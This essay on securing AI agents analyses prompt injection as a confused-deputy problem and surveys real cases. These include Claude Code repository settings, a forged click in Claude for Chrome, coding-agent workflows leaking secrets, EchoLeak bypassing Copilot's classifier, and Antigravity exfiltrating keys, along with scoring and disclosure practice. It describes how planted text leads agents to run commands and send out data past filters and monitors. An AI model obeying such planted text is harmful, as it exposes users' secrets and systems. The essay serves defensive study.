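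The calendar attack most resembles phishing. Willison (2025), in *26th August 2025*, quotes Anthropic making this comparison when it first tested its browser agent. The comparison fits the model, because training makes both people and models harder to fool but not immune. It fits the whole agent less well, because an agent can act only through tool calls and the harness can check each one, whereas few employers could check everything an employee does.

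Repeatability matters because developers usually confirm a repair by trying the attack again. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages that an agent loaded automatically to preview a link. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The agent, running on the small model qwen2.5:7b, sent private data to the researchers' server in about 89% of 480 runs. The planted pages may have differed in persuasiveness, but a developer would have learned little from a single run. If an attack works 20% of the time and a repair does nothing, ten attempts will still all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

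### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), changing some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

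SYSX also contained BILL, the file that held the billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler could have refused to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code. It could have refused BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one.

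Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A user creates the same kind of problem by connecting a calendar to an agent that already has a command tool. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, retell the story with a new feature as the trigger instead of a new permission. In that version, the compiler could already write to the billing file, and the problem began when customers could choose where the debugging output went.

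In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The customer's authority covered the customer's files, and its license covered SYSX. When the compiler asked to open a file, it supplied only the name, and the operating system accepted the request if either source allowed it. This is the ambient authority that Bouras and colleagues describe in coding agents.

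Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had permissions that did not concern files.

Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. GNU explains that the confused deputy problem can arise when a system separates these two functions. Under Hardy's scheme, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each customer would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive debugging output. A customer without access to BILL could not pass a capability for it. CSRF tokens work on a similar principle, because the bank accepts a request only if it includes a token that another site's page cannot obtain.

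Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS was built on capabilities, so he had an interest in reporting that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals. The compiler example doesn't depend on that claim.

Capabilities would help agents too. If a host gave an agent a capability for the user's calendar and none for the command line, no calendar entry could make it run a command. But an agent that needs both would hold both, and everything in its context can affect how the model uses them. Lan and colleagues note that the uncertainty with an agent is about what the user intended, whereas in the classical problem of Hardy's compiler it was about whose authority a request should use. The compiler received the customer's file name in a place reserved for it, so a programmer could know whose choice it was, but an agent told to "take care of it" has to work out from the calendar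 what the user wants.

### The "inherently confusable" model

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued that developers who think of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection will look for a cure that may not exist. He writes that in conventional flaws such as SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's code runs in other people's browsers through a website they trust), a system runs data as instructions.

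David C's next premise is that these systems process data and instructions differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. A careless program pastes the surname into the text of the query, and the database receives both as one string. With a *parameterized query*, the program sends a query containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to compare with its records. He gives a similar example of some ARM processors, which tag areas of memory and enforce the separation between them.

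SQL injection has a good fix, but developers were slow to adopt it. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. Developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

David C then contrasts these systems with a language model, which predicts each next token from all the text before it and has no separate way to process instructions. Detectors, training and marking are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

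The conclusion is right about guarantees, because training still leaves some failure rate, however low, while a parameterized query excludes this kind of failure by design. But a model without a built-in separation between instructions and data can still learn to behave much as if it had one, and recent models have improved considerably in tests. David C's claim is also about current models, and his "may never" allows for a different kind of model.

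Perfectly separating commands from data inside the model would still not solve the whole problem. A database can always treat a surname as data because a surname never needs to act as a command, but an agent that follows a project's build guide has to take commands from it. Separation would also not have stopped the supplier's false account number, which was harmful purely as data.

It also doesn't follow from the argument that a stranger's text must be able to reach the command line. In the calendar example with labels, the harness blocks the call even if the entry completely fools the model, and it compares labels as exactly as the database handles a surname.

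David C accepts this. He recommends that designers concentrate on safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do, and he cites CaMeL as an early example. He suggests judging the danger of an agent without such safeguards by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. He says that if an organization cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards, the task may not suit a language model.

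The model lacks the boundary between data and instructions that a parameterized query enforces. A harness can enforce a different one by labeling text according to who could have influenced it, but someone then has to write a policy on what each party's text may affect. That policy can be wrong, and a strict one also blocks legitimate work. This is another difference from SQL injection, where parameterized queries still allow every lookup the application could make before.

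### Is this only an old bug under a new name?

The calendar attack differs from a conventional missing-validation bug because validation requires a description of acceptable input, and a calendar entry can contain any text. The engineer's maintenance schedule and the attacker's invitation could even use the same words. Validation still matters in agents: a harness should reject a payment whose amount is "not a number", for example, and Novee's attacks exploited poor checks on what commands contained.

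Filtering out suspicious phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a request, as David C points out. Filtering was never a good defense against SQL injection either. The apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL, but a website that rejects apostrophes also rejects customers named O'Brien. Parameterized queries made this kind of filtering unnecessary.

Validation is more useful for the calls a model produces. Lan and colleagues compare their attack with *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request for them. The attacker conventionally controls part of the request directly, but with an agent, the attacker writes ordinary language and the model constructs the request. The resulting request still has a specific destination that software can check. In their tests, limiting permitted domains and checking redirects worked considerably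 better than defenses in the prompt. These controls are close to per-call authorization, because even a well-formed web address may be one the agent should not contact.

Excessive permissions are only part of the problem. The calendar agent could not have run the attacker's code without a command tool, and many agents have more access than their work requires. Removing that access is often the easiest repair, but an attacker can also misuse a permission that the agent needs, such as the payment agent's permission to change the shop's payout account.

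The same is true of Hardy's compiler. If Tymshare had replaced its broad license with the minimum it needed, permission to write only to STAT, BILL would have been safe. But a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too.

There is also a good case that these failures are an old problem renamed. An agent misled by untrusted data into misusing its privileges is a confused deputy, and Denning's lattice model, capability-based security and least privilege all existed long before language models. Agent designers would save time by reading that literature.

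Engineers have to repair an agent differently from a conventional confused deputy. Tymshare could alter its compiler so that each request used the right authority, but nobody can edit a language model so that each sentence it reads carries only the authority of whoever wrote it. Engineers therefore have to put the repair in the software around the model. More people can also attack an agent, because a stranger can influence it with ordinary sentences, whereas Hardy's customer had to know the name of a system file.

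Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary in *Black Hat 2026*, they found that the bug is the framework, not prompt injection. The vulnerabilities show that frameworks contain conventional flaws that need conventional repairs. Fixing those flaws would not necessarily make an agent safe, since LayerX's calendar attack used only tools that worked as their makers intended.

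### Repository settings that ran commands

Some attacks on agents exploit both a conventional software flaw and the model's tendency to follow instructions planted in untrusted data. Analysts can separate the two causes by asking whether the attack would still work if one of them were fixed. If it would work against a model that never follows planted instructions, at least part of the cause is conventional. Correcting program errors cannot be enough to stop an attack that would work even if every program did exactly what its developers specified.

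One set of flaws in Claude Code was entirely conventional. Claude Code reads settings from a file in the project's repository so that everyone on a team has the same configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore change the settings. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point describe three ways they exploited this.

They first used *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. They added a hook that opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. When they started Claude Code, it asked whether they trusted the folder. After they agreed, the calculator opened without the separate approval request that Claude Code showed for other commands. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning in August 2025.

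The researchers then found settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance. Starting a server runs a command, and this time the calculator opened while the trust prompt was still on the screen. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Another setting could send Claude Code's network traffic and the user's Anthropic key to an attacker's server before the user had answered the trust prompt.

Claude Code ran commands or sent traffic before it had proper consent, and the behavior was fully repeatable. The model did not trigger these actions, so even a perfectly resistant model would not have prevented them. ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers* quotes the researchers as calling the control model "inverted" when code runs before trust is established. Anthropic fixed the order by making MCP servers and network requests wait until the user has agreed.

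The patches did not settle how much a user's agreement to trust a folder should cover. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI after the patches and found that all four could start servers defined by a project as soon as the user trusted its folder. In automated runs of Claude Code, the trust prompt never appeared. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* adds that trust in a folder extends to every later change by any contributor. Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating the behavior as a bug.

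The vendors have a point, because people who trust a project expect its tools to work without constant permission prompts. But a developer who trusts a folder today cannot know what someone will add to it next month. This remaining problem concerns consent, and it would exist even in a code editor with no language model.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude operate websites where the user is logged in. In April 2026, LayerX found that another extension could give Claude arbitrary instructions through the claude.ai website, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

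The security company Manifold then found that another extension could still start those tasks. Claude for Chrome waited for a button click but did not check whether it came from a person or a script, even though browsers record the difference. According to The Hacker News (2026), the user still had to approve the task in the default mode, but it ran immediately in "Act without asking" mode. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

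Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic's May patch limited what others could ask for but did not restrict who could ask. The patch was worthwhile because it stopped attackers from writing the instructions, but the check on the click was still missing. Manifold reported this on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined the extension's code and found no patch as of 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension became generally available in late August, so later versions may behave differently.

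Manifold's label for the flaw, indirect prompt injection, fits badly because the attacker plants no text and the instructions are Anthropic's own. The attack works with several Claude models, and The Hacker News correctly concludes that the bug is in the extension. The flaw closely resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), since a script forges a request and the extension carries it out with the user's access. Checking the click would be a conventional local patch.

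*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats the forged click and three other attacks from July, including one on agent memory, as examples of the same flaw. All four show what can happen when an agent has access to private accounts. But the forged click has a fix that Manifold says takes one line of code, and poisoned memory has no such fix. Checking clicks also wouldn't protect a user who starts the Gmail task personally, because Claude would still read whatever strangers had sent.

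A later case shows that removing one feature can leave similar access in place. Claude Dispatch lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. In November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman notes that other Claude features also let the web version direct an agent on the user's machine.

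### Novee's attacks on three coding agents

Elad Meged's attacks on AI vendors' repositories, which he presented in full at Black Hat in August 2026, required both misleading a model and exploiting ordinary software flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ran coding agents automatically in their own public GitHub repositories. A stranger could file an issue, and the agent would read it while it had access to the company's credentials. The settings were the companies' own defaults, so they could not blame careless users.

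Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes a common pattern in the results, in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part relies on that mark while using more authority than the original decision allowed for. The same failure occurred at Tymshare, where a license meant for statistics also covered the billing file.

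Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. In the first, 23 checks treated part of a command as harmless text, but the program that ran the command treated it as the location of another program to start. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Meged got secrets out through read commands that ran without approval. Finally, he sent data out through the public download counts of a website that Claude Code could always contact.

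Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two flaws, which it rates together at 10 out of 10. In automated runs, Gemini CLI trusted the folder it started in and loaded settings from it, so a stranger's settings could run code without the model deciding anything. Gemini CLI also ignored detailed limits on commands when users had switched off approvals, so a user who allowed one harmless command in effect allowed them all. An attacker could exploit this second flaw through planted text, but only if the model proposed the command. Witts reports another isolation failure, in which a process that was not supposed to have access to secrets could read them from the process that started it.

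Google now requires users to state that they trust a folder, and it enforces the limits on commands. Users whose agents read strangers' text still have to secure their own workflows.

OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. Meged used the first run to put instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md`, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted guidance. OpenAI separated the runs into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that OpenAI also documented the file as untrusted input, but that other organizations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

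According to Witts, the companies have patched all the vulnerabilities. The patches fixed the faulty checks and weak isolation that made the attacks so damaging, but instructions in an issue can still mislead the models. Meged twice found a new way to get secrets out of Claude Code after Anthropic had closed an earlier one, as one would expect when the model can still be misled. But each patch reduced what a misled model could do, and an agent with few enough dangerous options may be safe to use.

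MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the public record for the last Claude Code flaw, attributes the flaw entirely to the list of approved websites. The list covered a whole site, including pages that an attacker controlled, and Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The record mentions untrusted text in the model's context only as something an attacker needs to exploit the flaw reliably.

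## Why scanners, monitoring and vulnerability reports handle them badly

According to the public record for the last Claude Code flaw, users should install the patched version. Most security work aims for a clear step like this, but often there is none when a stranger's text makes an agent misuse tools that work properly. The difficulties start before anyone notices an attack.

### Planning and testing before release

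*Threat modeling* usually starts with a diagram of how data moves through a system. Engineers mark the trust boundaries and ask what an attacker could do at each one. The method assumes the designers know the routes in advance, but an agent's model chooses the next tool at run time. Engineers can allow for this by mapping every possible path, as toxic flow analysis does. The diagram will include more paths than the agent normally uses, but it will show where to remove a tool or add a check.

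A *static scanner* examines source code without running it. Many scanners trace data from outsiders to dangerous operations, such as database queries. In an agent, the data passes through the model, whose output the code does not determine. The scanner may be unable to trace the data past the model, or it may assume that any input can reach any tool and flag nearly every useful agent. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. It can miss a calendar entry that asks for a software build, because the entry is ordinary text and the agent does not crash when it obeys.

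Both tools still find conventional flaws around the model. For instance, a fuzzer could have caught ScopeGate's early mistake with "not a number" amounts. For prompt injection, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, recommends design reviews and simulated attacks on the running system. It also advises developers to repeat each test several times, because the output varies, and to test again whenever they change the model.

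This means testing takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs to see it fail in all of 299 independent runs (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Those runs cover only one planted text and one version of the model.

### Checking who is asking

Access control checks whether the account making a request has permission. An agent normally acts through its user's or company's account, so its request will pass this check even if a stranger prompted it. Google had this problem in the GitHub repository for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026).

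One agent read each new public issue and posted an analysis as a comment, using an account called `adk-bot`. A second agent, which could edit code and open pull requests, started when an owner, member or collaborator posted a certain command as a comment. Pillar Security found that a stranger's issue could lead the first agent to post that command. Because `adk-bot` was a collaborator, the comment started the second agent. The researchers ran code of their choice on the machine running that agent and took the bot's access token.

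The check correctly identified the account that posted the comment, but not who had caused the bot to post it. Google also limited which commands the privileged agent could run, but the agent's other tools were enough to get around the limit. Google deleted three workflows in June 2026. The tests do not show that anyone else used the attack, and the public evidence does not establish how much an attacker could have done with the credentials.

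Access control still determines how much a misled agent can damage. Pillar recommends giving each bot its own account and narrower permissions. It also recommends a start signal that untrusted text cannot produce, much like the secret token that protects a bank's forms from forged requests.

### Watching programs, traffic and wording

Endpoint monitoring records what programs do on a computer, and network monitoring records its traffic. Both look for activity that is unusual or known to be harmful. A coding agent routinely downloads packages, starts programs and uses credentials, so an attacker's command may look like the agent's normal work.

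A data leak can look just as ordinary. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a test by Miggo Security in which a stranger sent a calendar invitation containing planted text. When the user asked Google's assistant Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, then gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. A network monitor would have recorded only Google's assistant using Google's calendar. Google has since fixed the flaw.

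A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 commands a day and one comes from an attacker. A monitor that catches 99% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day. Staff who investigate 100 harmless commands every day may well dismiss the malicious one.

Monitoring helps investigators more if its logs link each action to the text that led to it. Besides the command, an investigator needs the model's proposed call, the context at that step, the source of each piece of text, and a record of who or what approved the call. The investigator could then trace a command to a false bug report and find other agents that had read the same report. Such logs would contain copies of private emails and files, so the company running the agents would have to protect them.

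Filters search incoming text for wording associated with attacks, but attackers can reword their text. MITRE rates proper input sanitization as highly effective against prompt injection, which is true in its own example, where a program expects two catalog numbers and can reject anything else. A program can't check an email this way because emails have no fixed form. A filter's alert can still warn a company that someone is attempting an attack.

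### EchoLeak, from report to patch

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. The team called the attack EchoLeak.

Before answering a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context. If the search brought in the stranger's email, text planted there led Copilot to put private data from the context into a web address. A request to that address then sent the data to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of several bypasses, which included evading Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and a safeguard that removes links.

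Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports Aim's claim that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context. This leak is serious but narrower than access to all the company's files, because the context contains only the conversation and what Copilot has retrieved.

Microsoft finished its patch in May and published an advisory on 11 June that identified the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and called it "AI command injection". The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

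Established practice worked well for EchoLeak, partly because Microsoft controlled the whole product and could accept the report, find where the data escaped and block that path itself. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls the attack a variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Each of those products met all three conditions of his lethal trifecta, and patching Copilot did not protect the others.

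### What a CVE record can describe

A *CVE identifier* is a unique label for a publicly known vulnerability, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they mean the same one. Each identifier has a record that names the product and normally its affected versions. Security teams compare these with the software they have installed.

GCVE, a public vulnerability database, shows a dash instead of a version number for EchoLeak. That is understandable for a cloud service, since customers do not choose their version. The ADK attack fits the format even less well. The weakness was in Google's own repository workflows, not in the package that developers download, so a version number would not help another company with similar workflows.

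A vulnerability record for LayerX's calendar attack could name Claude Desktop, the calendar connector or Desktop Commander, but each did what its maker intended. Listing all three would alert many users who had installed only one of the connectors and were not exposed to the attack.

### Why severity scores vary

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on a set of answers about it. In version 3.1, the scorer states whether an attacker needs network access or an account, whether a user has to take part, and how much the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The scorer also describes the damage and whether it spreads beyond the part of the system responsible for the flaw.

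The table applies the version 3.1 formula to the calendar attack. Every row assumes that the attacker works over a network, has no account, and does the greatest possible damage to secrecy, integrity and availability.

| How the scorer treats the calendar attack | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's request does not count as taking part | 10.0 |
| The user's request counts as taking part | 9.6 |
| The model's uncertain response also counts as an outside condition | 8.3 |
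| The damage also counts as staying within the responsible component | 7.5 |

Each reading is defensible, but a score of 9.6 is officially labeled "critical" while 8.3 is labeled "high". Disagreements like the one between LayerX and Geordie therefore don't necessarily mean that either side was careless.

Version 3.1 also directs scorers to assume the product is already in the vulnerable configuration. This makes sense for a setting inside one product, but an agent's configuration can include connectors from several other companies, and the score will not show how few users have that combination. Settings can matter just as much, so Manifold gave the forged click in Claude for Chrome two scores.

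The CVSS severity formula doesn't include an attack's success rate. The closest metric, attack complexity, can only be low or high. An attack that works 2% of the time could get the same score as one that works 90% of the time, and a new model might change the rate even if the rest of the product stays the same. A vendor could make the score more useful by publishing the tools, settings, model version and number of attempts alongside it.

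### Two categories for the same attack

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts vulnerabilities by the kind of mistake that causes them. CWE-1427, which MITRE added in November 2024, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection, which encourages the comparison with SQL injection that David C warns against. According to a note in the entry, indirect prompt injection may belong in a different category if the underlying mistake was trusting a third party's text.

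MITRE's *CWE-441* describes the confused deputy as a product that passes on a request without adequately preserving its original source. In its hardware example, a microcontroller running untrusted code cannot read some protected data, so it has a memory controller copy the data instead. The memory controller makes the request under its own identity and succeeds. The fix is for the memory controller to pass on the microcontroller's identity, so that the protected component can reject the request.

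CWE-441 suggests the better repair for the calendar attack. A developer who starts from CWE-1427 will probably try to improve the prompt, while one who starts from CWE-441 will look at how the harness records where text came from. But CWE-441 is very broad. MITRE notes that the confused deputy could be considered part of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, even buffer overflows and SQL injection. The hardware repair is also harder to apply to an agent, because both the user and the stranger contributed to the request.

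The number of vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1427 is a poor guide to how common these failures are. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19. One, from August 2026, is in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where planted text could bypass the consent step for shell commands in versions before 0.8.0. Similar attacks can end up in other categories when the person filing the report blames a permission or a list of approved sites. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the page for CWE-1427 in its D3FEND catalog of defenses, is experimental and lists no countermeasures.

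### Google's policy on Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around an agent, on 18 November 2025. Within days, several researchers had reported attacks. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes one by the company PromptArmor, which wrote a web page disguised as a technical guide. The agent read the page, collected cloud keys and code from the user's project, and sent them to a website that was on Antigravity's default list of permitted sites and where the attacker could read them.

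Google published a list of "known issues". According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Google acknowledged in one entry that untrusted text could lead the agent to leak data, and in the other that such text could make the agent run commands if the user had allowed automatic execution. Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with automatic execution off. Under the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier Google program already excluded known problems from rewards.

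Google could class an issue as known and still plan to fix it. One researcher said Google had marked his report as intended behavior, but Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, notes that Google said it was working on fixes.

Mindgard's own report was a difficult case for the policy. In the attack it described, a malicious project author put instructions for the agent in the project's repository. Once a user had trusted the project and sent any message, the agent copied a settings file into a folder that Antigravity loaded at startup. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command every time it started, even after being reinstalled. The attack worked with automatic execution off.

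On 21 November, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the list. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened it the same day. On 25 November, Mindgard found that Google had widened the list's entry on data leaks to cover more routes. Google later told Mindgard that its product team would decide whether a fix was needed.

Mindgard was right that neither entry covered its attack, which installed a lasting backdoor without using the command tool. Its argument that the attack was not prompt injection is weaker. Mindgard points out that Antigravity treated the project's instructions as trusted rules, but an outsider had written them.

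Listing all of these problems as "known issues" also obscured which ones Google could fix quickly. In May 2025, Rehberger had reported similar weaknesses to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. One was that no person had to approve calls to MCP tools. Programmers can add an approval step without changing the model, and Rehberger considered such fixes relatively simple.

Google's later decisions have been more mixed. CyberScoop reports that Pillar disclosed an Antigravity flaw on 6 January 2026, and that Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1, released in June, requires confirmation in strict mode before the agent opens certain sensitive folders.

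In July, however, Google lowered the severity of two further reports from Pillar, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It classified one as a valid vulnerability but considered it hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted text (Pillar Security's *the week of sandbox escapes* reproduces the decision). That obstacle may be smaller than it sounds, because when Mindgard tested Antigravity, a user who declined to trust a project could not use the agent at all.

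Google's broader reward program for AI flaws, announced in October 2025, judges attacks by their effects. heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme* reports that it covers prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or a connected product. SecurityWeek puts the standard top reward for changing a victim's account or data at $20,000 in Google's main products. Judging attacks by their effects is a better test than checking whether planted text can influence a model, which is already known to be possible.

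### Who should prevent the attack

Model makers do not choose the tools that customers connect, and no training will make a model resist every attack. But they know more than their customers about how often their models fail, and several also make the harness that runs the tool calls.

A connector's developer has a stronger case for denying responsibility. Desktop Commander receives a command without the conversation that led to it, so it cannot distinguish a user's command from one that a calendar entry prompted. Its developer can still provide narrower tools or require confirmation, and the developer of a connector that reads outside data can mark the parts that strangers wrote.

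Data services are built to accept text from outsiders, and they cannot check how every sentence might affect every possible agent. Sentry made a version of this argument. It is weaker when a service supplies its own connector, because the service then knows that agents will read the text.

In its reply to LayerX, Anthropic placed responsibility on users, who choose their tools and permissions. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that Google likewise warns Antigravity's users about the risks when they start. Holding users responsible is fair when they understand a warning and deliberately switch off a protection, but less fair when the product needs that permission to work or when the danger comes from a combination that no warning mentioned.

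The maker of the harness is usually best placed to prevent an attack, because only the harness has the user's request, the source of each tool result and the proposed call at the same time. The operator still has to supply the policy, such as a shop's list of verified accounts. When one company makes the model, the harness and the connectors, it has little reason to leave the problem to its users.

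### What standards ask for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first risk on the list is agent goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. Others include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. OWASP recommends protections against each risk, but following them is voluntary.

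The European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a specification for securing AI systems, in April 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. To comply, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risks of granting them. Operators must also log system and user actions. In January 2026, ETSI published a European Standard, EN 304 223, built on the same principles.

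These requirements would have removed the command tool from many agents that only needed to read a calendar. They would help less with the shop's payment agent, because a log of its actions might not show that the account number came from a stranger's email.
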